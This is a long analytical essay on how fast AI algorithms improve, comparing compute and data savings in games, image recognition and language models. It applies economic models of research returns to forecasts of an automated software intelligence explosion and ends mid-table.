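An algorithm can need less experience without needing less compute. Researchers retuned an existing algorithm to learn more from each Atari frame, which cut the number of frames it needed by more than a factor of ten. But one retuned version used 32 times as much compute per frame, so its total compute may well have gone up. The figures for experience still matter for automated research to the extent that each experiment is expensive, because a system that learns from fewer experiments would then be especially valuable.

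Chess has the longest record. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes matches between Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, in which the older program got extra time. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well, which is 0.19 OOM of progress a year. The matches were all fast games, and the result might differ with longer thinking times. In the TalkChess forum thread *The future of computer chess*, a participant reported a similar test over 15 years. Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost heavily to a 2020 version of Stockfish even with 1,000 times as long to think, which implies more than 0.2 OOM a year.

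These tests measure the compute a program uses to choose its moves, whereas the figures for Go and Dota measure the compute used to train it. The results also depend on whether the programs are compared on old or modern hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed two tests: how much less compute a new program needs to match an old one running on old hardware, and how much more the old program needs to match the new one running on modern hardware. He suggested that the answers might be as far apart as 100-fold and 10,000-fold. Programmers design each version for the computers of its time, so an old program may make poor use of a modern machine. The Stockfish and Fruit matches resemble the second test, so their results probably reflect some adaptation to bigger computers as well as improvements that would have helped at any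 scale.

### The trap of short windows

If a saving of factor F takes m months, the usual way to annualise it is:

$$\text{annual factor} = F^{12/m}$$

OpenAI's summary of the research, *AI and Efficiency*, dates Rerun to three months after the original. A fivefold saving every three months compounds to 5⁴, or 625-fold, a year. Hernandez and Brown give the interval as two months, which compounds to 5⁶, or 15,625-fold. This one-month disagreement about the same pair of training runs changes the annual rate by a factor of 25.

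Even the lower rate makes no sense as a forecast. After two years of 625-fold annual improvement, the compute needed to train Rerun would fall from 150 petaflop/s-days to about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second would finish the training in five and a half minutes, less time than a single game of Dota takes.

The rate should be measured over the time it took to produce the improvement, which can be longer than the interval between two results. OpenAI's staff were learning how to train Rerun with less compute throughout the life of the original system. About ten and a half months passed between the start of the original run in June 2018 and the start of Rerun in May 2019, which gives an improvement of roughly sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOM. This starting point is also a judgement, but the interval includes most of the work.

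AlphaZero's figure is open to the same doubt. The one-year interval is the time between two journal articles, but DeepMind released its first AlphaZero paper two months after the one on AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaZero was already eight times as efficient by then, the annualised gain would be 8⁶, or about 262,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown warn that their results for Go and Dota are in a different regime from results achieved over many years by a whole research community.

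Short windows also magnify measurement errors. If an estimate of compute is too high by a factor of 1.5, the annual factor is too high by a factor of 5 over a three-month window, but by only about 5% over eight years.

People are also likely to notice a short interval because something dramatic happened in it. Dorner found only marginal improvements on Atari for more than a year and a half around 2016, followed by rapid gains in 2017 once researchers had found a new approach. Someone who measured only the second period would have missed the slow progress before it. Extrapolating a fast trend also soon leads to absurd results. In one of Dorner's walking tasks, the amount of experience needed fell by half every five months. If that continued, a simulated robot would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years.

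This table puts all the rates on one scale:

| Comparison | What researchers reduced | Saving | Period | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero (Go) | Training compute | 8× | 1 year | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun (Dota 2), between results | Training compute | 5× | 2 to 3 months | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| The same, from start to start | Training compute | 5× | 10.5 months | 0.8 |
| ELF OpenGo to KataGo (Go) | Training compute | 9× to 50× | About 14 months, counted from AlphaZero | 0.8 to 1.5 |
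| Hex | Nothing: the method stayed the same | None | None | No rate |
| Atari | Experience | 2× | 10 to 18 months | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Simulated robots, exact data | Experience | 2× | 5 to 24 months | 0.15 to 0.72 |
| Simulated robots, images | Experience | 2× | 4 to 9 months | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| Stockfish 3 to 13 (chess) | Compute per move | 32× | 8 years | 0.19 |
| Fruit 2.1 to Stockfish (chess) | Compute per move | Over 1,000× | 15 years | Over 0.2 |

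If we exclude the range of 2.8 to 4.2, the training compute needed in self-play games fell by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 OOM a year. This estimate is based on three pairs of systems, and each comparison begins soon after a system first reached a new level of play. The chess figures are much lower and come from a field where people had already spent decades looking for improvements. Over five years, AlphaZero's rate compounds to a saving of about 33,000-fold, and Stockfish's to about 9-fold. A forecaster who wants a rate for several years should give little weight to AlphaZero's, because nobody has observed it for longer than about a year.

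The latest of these figures comes from 2021, and newer work on self-play does not necessarily update them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), for example, is about how strength grows with compute and network size. Its results for Connect Four and Pentago resemble Jones's for Hex, but they do not measure how quickly researchers find better methods.

### Why games may have improved unusually fast

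Games combine exact scores with very cheap trials. KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games in about 513 GPU-days, or less than 11 seconds of GPU time per game, including the time spent training the network. If each trial were a small machine learning experiment that took one GPU-hour, the same number of trials would need about 480 GPU-years. Dorner cites a system that generated a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for $25. (Open-ended research has no comparable simulator.)

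Trials that take little compute help researchers as well as the programs they train. Wu could test a new idea by training a Go program for two days on fewer than 30 GPUs, while many of the experiments that improve large language models need much more compute. This is a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress in AI research than in Go, even with equally good researchers.

Dota is an example of how slower feedback makes progress harder. A game can take up to two hours, and in OpenAI's early system the network learned only from completed games. By then the data were often hours old, and learning from them was frequently useless or harmful. OpenAI solved this by sending short pieces of unfinished games to be used for training. Because a win or loss at the end was too little to learn from efficiently, OpenAI also rewarded the system for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources,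 using a scoring scheme that team members had designed from their knowledge of the game.

Progress in games also started from a low level of investment. Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Brundage found no other Go program with more than about 36 CPUs, although Facebook's used 64 GPUs. Adding hardware without changing the algorithm raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. The smallest version was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs, so much of the apparent leap came from a large company spending far more on the problem than anyone had before.

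In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and forecast superhuman play in four years, which was off by about one year. Progress in chess has been even more regular. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found a roughly linear rise in the rating of the best program, with no jump equivalent to ten or more years of earlier progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of earlier progress and came partly from new hardware in the tests.

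Efficiency was neglected too. A team trying to reach a new level of play for the first time has little reason to save compute, so its first success is usually wasteful, and others can then make large savings quickly. KataGo is a good example, because Wu achieved most of its savings with modest resources. Such savings are less likely in frontier language models, since their developers already spend heavily and have a strong incentive to reduce the cost. A new kind of AI system might have as much waste to remove as AlphaZero did.

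These figures may also be too low, because Hernandez and Brown start their comparison once a system has reached the target, which leaves out the advances that made the target reachable. They suggest that DQN, DeepMind's 2013 system for Atari, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach the same strength at Go. If so, the research that led to AlphaGo was worth at least 3 OOM, none of which appears in the table. Nobody has run that experiment, so the 1,000-fold estimate is only a guess.

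Chess may give too low a rate of progress because people chose it for its long record, and Go may give too high a rate because people remember the breakthrough. A commenter on Christiano's proposal argued that chess has a long record only because progress was slow, and that it improved through an accumulation of tricks specific to chess. On other problems, the commenter said, a single paper has reduced the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Another commenter objected that modern programs get their strength mainly from neural networks, so the record of older programs is a poor guide. Christiano replied that he would still learn something about neural networks if research in a few different fields turned out to have similar returns. That seems right, but it requires data from several fields.

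### What happened after superhuman play

Progress in Go didn't slow down at human level. When DeepMind tested its programs against one another, the version that beat Lee Sedol had a rating of 3,739. AlphaGo Zero, after a longer training run of 40 days with a larger network, had a rating of 5,185. Under Elo's formula, the older program would be expected to win about one game in 4,000. The older program also used 48 of Google's AI chips to choose its moves, while AlphaGo Zero used four. Human ability was evidently not close to any limit on how well a program can play.

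However, progress in these games has limits. Jones compared his Hex programs with one that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, and the best of them matched it. Beyond that point, more compute cannot add strength, although researchers can still reduce the compute needed to get there. Small networks stopped improving earlier, at a level that depended on their size. A forecaster who extrapolated from the steep part of such a curve would badly overestimate later progress. The limit also takes more compute to reach as the problem gets harder. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven.

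Strong chess programs can keep improving while their Elo ratings barely change, because draws keep the rating gap small. In 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, which by the usual formula is a lead of only about 100 Elo points. In Go, where there were no draws, AlphaZero had a lead of about 70 points over the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero despite losing 40 of 100 games. Draws are therefore one reason to measure progress by the compute needed for a fixed result, as Hernandez and Brown did, instead of by Elo points gained.

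Programs that were superhuman on average also had serious weaknesses. OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in April 2019, and the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public, and its developers had trained it for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as in Wu's original run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that researchers beat it with programs trained specifically to exploit it.

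KataGo's rating did not indicate this. Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Jones notes that this need not hold, and that in a game like rock-paper-scissors the ratings carry no information. An opponent built to exploit one program can beat it without being good at Go in general, and years of self-play had not exposed KataGo to enough such opponents.

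## Measuring the rate of progress in image recognition and language models

Image classifiers and language models are scored on fixed tests, whereas Elo ratings compare game programs only with one another. Researchers can therefore choose a test score and track over several years how much less compute each new method needs to reach it. Yet published rates of progress for language models range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because people use the same name for several different quantities.

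### Holding the score fixed

The basic method has three steps:

1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. For each date, find the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone had reached that score.
3. Plot the logarithm of that compute against the date and fit a straight line. Its slope is the rate in OOMs a year.

Hernandez and Brown did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. OpenAI lists the networks that set each new record for efficiency:

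| Network | Date | Training compute (teraflop/s-days) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 3.1 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 0.71 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 0.28 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 0.15 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 0.12 | 25× |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 0.069 | 44× |

A line through these six points falls by 0.23 OOM a year, so the compute needed halved every 16 months. Progress was quite uneven, however. The saving took more than two and a half years to grow from 4.3-fold to 11-fold, then nearly doubled in 11 weeks of 2017.

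The rate also depends on the score. An old method can usually reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, but it may never reach a hard one, however much it gets, so nearly all progress at a hard score looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly with a single guess halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 84% halves every 5.4 months and for 88% every three weeks.

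They therefore fitted a statistical model to a dataset of more than a hundred networks instead of tracking one score. In their model, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute (coefficient 0.154), with the year (0.159) and with the number of training images. A year of better methods is then worth as much as multiplying compute by

$$e^{0.159/0.154} \approx 2.8$$

Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gives a slightly slower rate, at which the compute needed halves every nine months. This is a 2.5-fold reduction per year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.0. Epoch AI's 2023 forecast of transformative AI also used 0.4 orders of magnitude per year.

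Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their rate is higher than Hernandez and Brown's. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy as their target, which is easy to reach by later standards. They also relied mostly on modern re-implementations of old networks, which benefit from newer software libraries and so make the old methods look better than they were.

### Why the language-model estimates differ so much

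Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then post-train it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers only pretraining. It fits a statistical model to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. This is the source of the familiar figure of threefold progress a year (more exactly 2.8). The original 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After an update to the data, it widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

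Estimates that include some post-training tend to be higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of about 3.6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single scale of ability. Its main method gives 6-fold a year, an alternative regression gives 20-fold, and a direct comparison of later models with earlier ones gives about 10-fold. Epoch AI reviewed these estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though it says the guess might change from day to day.

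The intervals are wide mainly because there is little data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so few benchmarks span many years. Fitting a line to two or three models can give absurd results, as with the short windows in Go and Dota. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would compound to a 240-million-fold reduction over a year.

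The statistical models can also rest on false assumptions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. One simple check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, from 2020. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this implies a 2-fold to 5-fold saving in compute each year.

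### Catching up is easier than leading

The highest rates are for how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025, fitting a line for each of several capability levels. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights for the levels was about 60-fold. The slopes varied widely, and one implied a saving of 30,000-fold a year. After considering other evidence, MIRI expected 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

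A follower has several advantages. It knows that the capability is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The leader may also have left large inefficiencies to remove, as with AlphaZero.

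These advantages help the leading company much less. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but does not let the leader reach a higher capability with the same compute. A forecaster who applies the 60-fold rate to the frontier would therefore greatly overestimate its progress.

| What the estimate covers | Saving a year | OOM a year | Interval for the saving |
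|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | 0.23 | None given |
| Image recognition, statistical model | 2.5× | 0.40 | 1.4× to 10× (95%) |
| Language models, pretraining only | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Language models, with some post-training (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 3.6× | 0.55 | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Language models, many benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 0.78 | 2× to 50× (95%) |
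| Language models, all training (best guess) | 10× | 1.0 | 2× to 50× (80%) |
| Catching up with an existing language model | 20× | 1.3 | 2× to 200× (80%) |

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these rates treat a better method as saving the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose instead that the error that training can remove falls as C⁻ᵃ with the old method and as C⁻ᵇ with the new one, where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

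$$G(C) = k \times C^{p}, \quad \text{where } p = \frac{b}{a} - 1$$

If the two slopes are equal, p is zero and the saving is a constant k. If the new method has the steeper slope, its advantage grows as compute increases, even without further discoveries.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models. They first changed one component of a Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the encoding of word order. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the one from replacing LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale between 2012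 and 2023, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a 22,000-fold gain over that period.

They then compared families of models across a range of sizes. Epoch AI's example of LSTMs falling further behind Transformers as compute grows comes from this comparison. Undoing four later refinements to the Transformer barely changed the slope of its scaling curve, so most of the scale dependence came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

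Switching to Transformers gives an estimated 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, which divides compute better between model size and training text, multiplied this by 3.7, and the other improvements counted multiplied it by a further 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose effects depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

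The measured rate therefore depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models with the same method, a "mixture of experts" Transformer, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The developer's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers, so that growth rate is zero.

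The headline result is a long extrapolation from experiments that all used under 10¹⁸ operations, more than four orders of magnitude below its scale. It is also sensitive to the LSTM's exact slope. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% in each direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, so this qualitative finding is more reliable than the figure of 352.

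### What this means if compute stops growing

Past rates of progress come from years when training compute grew several-fold annually. Some of the gains depend on that scale, so these rates are too high for forecasting progress with a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI considers this a good reason to think an intelligence explosion is less likely. It also considers the threefold annual progress assumed at the start of many explosion models too low, so the two corrections partly offset each other.

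An extreme version of the correction counts only the gains that do not depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability* derives a figure of 2.6-fold over 11 years, or 9% a year, from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. It gives this figure a weight of one sixth in an average of four rates, and that average is 2.5-fold a year. For a forecast about fixed compute, 9% is surely too low, because a company that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them and would benefit immediately from a new method that works best at large scale. It would lose only the further growth in that benefit that more chips would bring.

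Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the historical rate should be reduced but thinks the reduction is small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between when a method is discovered and when its benefit is measured. In an example with invented numbers, mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it and by a factor of 4 once training runs are 1,000 times larger. Measuring the benefit only at the end would greatly overestimate the discovery's benefit at fixed compute.

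Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with a recent predecessor. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. In this example, the correction lowers the rate from 0.52 to 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

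Measuring more often reduces the error further. If progress is steady, compute grows only 1.3-fold in three months, and the methods change a quarter as much as they do in a year. With Davidson's numbers, measuring every three months instead of every year reduces the overstatement from 33% to about 7%.

The arithmetic is convincing, but the argument rests on a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. The argument also gives little reason to trust public estimates that span a decade, such as the threefold rate for pretraining. Scale dependence can make new ideas harder to discover, as well as making progress harder to measure. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea may look useless in small experiments and prove useful only in large ones, which a company with a fixed stock of chips can run less often. Forethought's *Notes on Implications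 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that scale dependence can support either side of the debate, depending on the rest of a forecaster's model.

### How much of the progress is better data

Cleaner or more relevant training text can improve a model without extra training compute. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains most past progress, which would weaken the case for a slowdown at fixed compute. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their algorithms do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

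In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared the contributions of data and model recipes to progress in pretraining. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two thirds of the total gain.

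Multiplying those savings gives 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, so the two kinds of improvement evidently overlap. The rate is also well below threefold a year, which Patel and Han attribute partly to the small scale of their models. Scale may also affect the division between data and recipes. Careful filtering helps small models a lot because they have little capacity to spare, while large models can absorb worse text. Better recipes also made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ operations does not measure.

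These results seem to conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who explain all but 6.5-fold of the 22,000-fold gain without any improvement in data. The apparent conflict is probably partly due to the studies' different measures. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and such scores are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Patel and Han measured how well models answer questions, which developers can improve by choosing the right training text. The share of progress due to data is therefore likely to be larger in forecasts of useful abilities than in forecasts of prediction error, but nobody has measured that share at the scale of the largest models.

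Whether automated researchers could keep improving the data depends on where the improvements come from. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that past improvements came mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which is ordinary work for machine learning researchers. Greenblatt similarly says that an AI system can filter a collection in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best version. Patel and Han's experiment supports this for filtering but did not study synthetic text. Filtering also requires a supply of text, and the forum post *most algorithmic progress is data progress* expects progress to slow once developers run out, between 2028 and 2031. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

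### Matching the rate to the question

Someone who wants to know when a capability will spread from the leading company to others should use the catch-up rate. The exact figure matters. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses limits on the compute that developers may use, cites a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a government set a limit of 10²⁶ operations to keep a dangerous capability out of reach, three years later the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ at the lower rate and 5 × 10²⁰ at the higher one.

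The frontier rates of 3.6-fold to 10-fold a year are more suitable for forecasting the most capable model at a given date if companies keep buying chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow 18-fold to 50-fold a year, or 1.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude. Scale dependence has little effect on this forecast because it assumes that compute keeps growing as it did in the historical record.

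The number of automated AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on the compute needed to run a model, which the training rates don't measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After separating out competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. That is close to the rate for pretraining, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating the two rates as confirming each other, and attributes most of the savings in running models to distillation.

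No published rate directly fits a forecast of progress with a fixed stock of chips. The best evidence would be a company's own comparison of successive methods at the same compute, which Davidson asks for. Without it, 10-fold a year is a generous upper starting point. Gundlach estimates a lower rate of about 1.6-fold a year in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, with data and model size held constant. This lower starting point suits someone who doubts that AI systems could keep improving the data. Both rates describe research by a rapidly growing human workforce, so neither is yet a rate per unit of research effort.

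## Correcting a past rate for the research effort behind it

Anyone who extrapolates a threefold annual improvement in algorithms assumes that the research effort behind it will keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If progress depends on that growth, a company that stops hiring and buying chips will see its progress slow. If AI systems take over the research, effort could grow faster than ever. To forecast either case, we need to know how much progress extra effort produces.

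### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model for this in 1995 to explain the growth of national economies. (He is not the Jones who trained programs to play Hex.) Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied it to software:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency that researchers have already reached. E is their current effort, and θ is a constant. Doubling effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Doubling efficiency divides the pace by 2^β, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

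Now suppose efficiency and effort both grow exponentially, at rates g_A and g_E. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. Each year, extra effort raises the logarithm of the right side by λg_E, and the loss of easy ideas lowers it by βg_A. The two must cancel:

$$\lambda g_E = \beta g_A \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_E}$$

This ratio is r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. (Cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort on this steady path, so a forecaster can count either.)

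If efficiency and effort both triple each year, r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If effort later grew only 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 1.5-fold a year too. If effort instead stopped growing, efficiency growth would keep slowing, and with β at 1, efficiency would rise 6.5-fold over the next five years. Extrapolating the old rate gives 243-fold.

Dividing one growth rate by another is a rough method. Erdil and colleagues warn that it can mislead when λ is small and growth has not been steady.

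### When AI systems supply the effort

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy example to explain what changes under full automation. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months rather than two, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. The pace stays the same if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

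In the Jones model, full automation on a fixed stock of chips makes effort proportional to efficiency. Replacing E with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1, that is 2^(1 − r). If the first doubling takes four months:

| r | Length of each doubling | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
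|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last | 32 months | 121 months |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.4 | 0.76 times the last | 12 months | 15 months |

With r at 1.4, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after 16.5 months. That can't happen, so the model must fail before then, for example because software approaches a physical limit.

Setting β to 1 also makes the acceleration look more abrupt than most forecasters expect. It implies a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling research effort would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, has a more typical default λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. That gives an r of 1.25, so progress accelerates gradually, with each doubling taking 95% as long as the last.

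Progress can also stay fast for a while when r is below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the most capable systems' current yearly improvement from software and hardware together.

### Estimates of the returns to research

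The best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers test proposed changes and record the gain in Elo. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests and converted Elo into efficiency by treating 100 points as about a doubling of computing time. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises this research, reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, so r for chess is probably below 1 but could be slightly above it.

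In four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years and the number of people publishing relevant work. They started with broad prior distributions for the parameters and updated them on that single rate. All four medians are above 1, but none is significantly above 1.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
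| Computer vision | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | Publishing authors | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| Linear programming | Publishing authors | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | Publishing authors | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | See below |

The figures also measure different outputs, training compute for vision and experience for reinforcement learning, while the feedback loop depends most directly on the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Epoch AI gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best, but chess is further from AI research than computer vision is.

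Eth and Davidson report that a preliminary Epoch AI analysis put r for language models at least as high as for vision. But r is still quite uncertain because measured rates of progress vary widely. If effort triples each year, 1.6-fold annual progress implies an r of 0.43, while 10-fold annual progress implies an r of 2.1.

The low figure for the US economy comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew 1.41% a year while research effort grew 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to the study's estimate of 0.32. Bloom and colleagues found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors also needed ever more research to sustain steady growth.

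Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but r can still be very high. Automated research therefore wouldn't necessarily slow down soon, though people sometimes take the growing difficulty of finding ideas as evidence that it would. Semiconductors are the best example. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that the cost of computing historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. These figures may be somewhat too high, but chip research evidently became harder while its returns stayed far above 1.

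Erdil and colleagues also found a weakness in the US estimate. Their own fit gave an r of about 0.25, but productivity and research effort rose together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. It's reasonable to believe that research raises productivity, but anyone who relies on the figure of 0.32 needs grounds for that belief other than these data.

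### Two forecasts from Forethought

Eth and Davidson estimated that r for AI software is currently between 1 and 4, after allowing for capability improvements not reflected in the efficiency data. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing, and concluded that an accelerating feedback loop was "at least decently likely".

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned this into a simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. Compute stays fixed from then on.

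They first estimated how much faster software would immediately improve. Five AI researchers surveyed expected overall progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Assuming that software accounts for half of progress, this means a tenfold speed-up in software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

A simple economic model gave a 15-fold increase in the pace of progress. It assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that λ is 0.6 for researchers working in parallel. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

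They then estimated r, starting with Epoch AI's figure for vision:

| Adjustment | Reason | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
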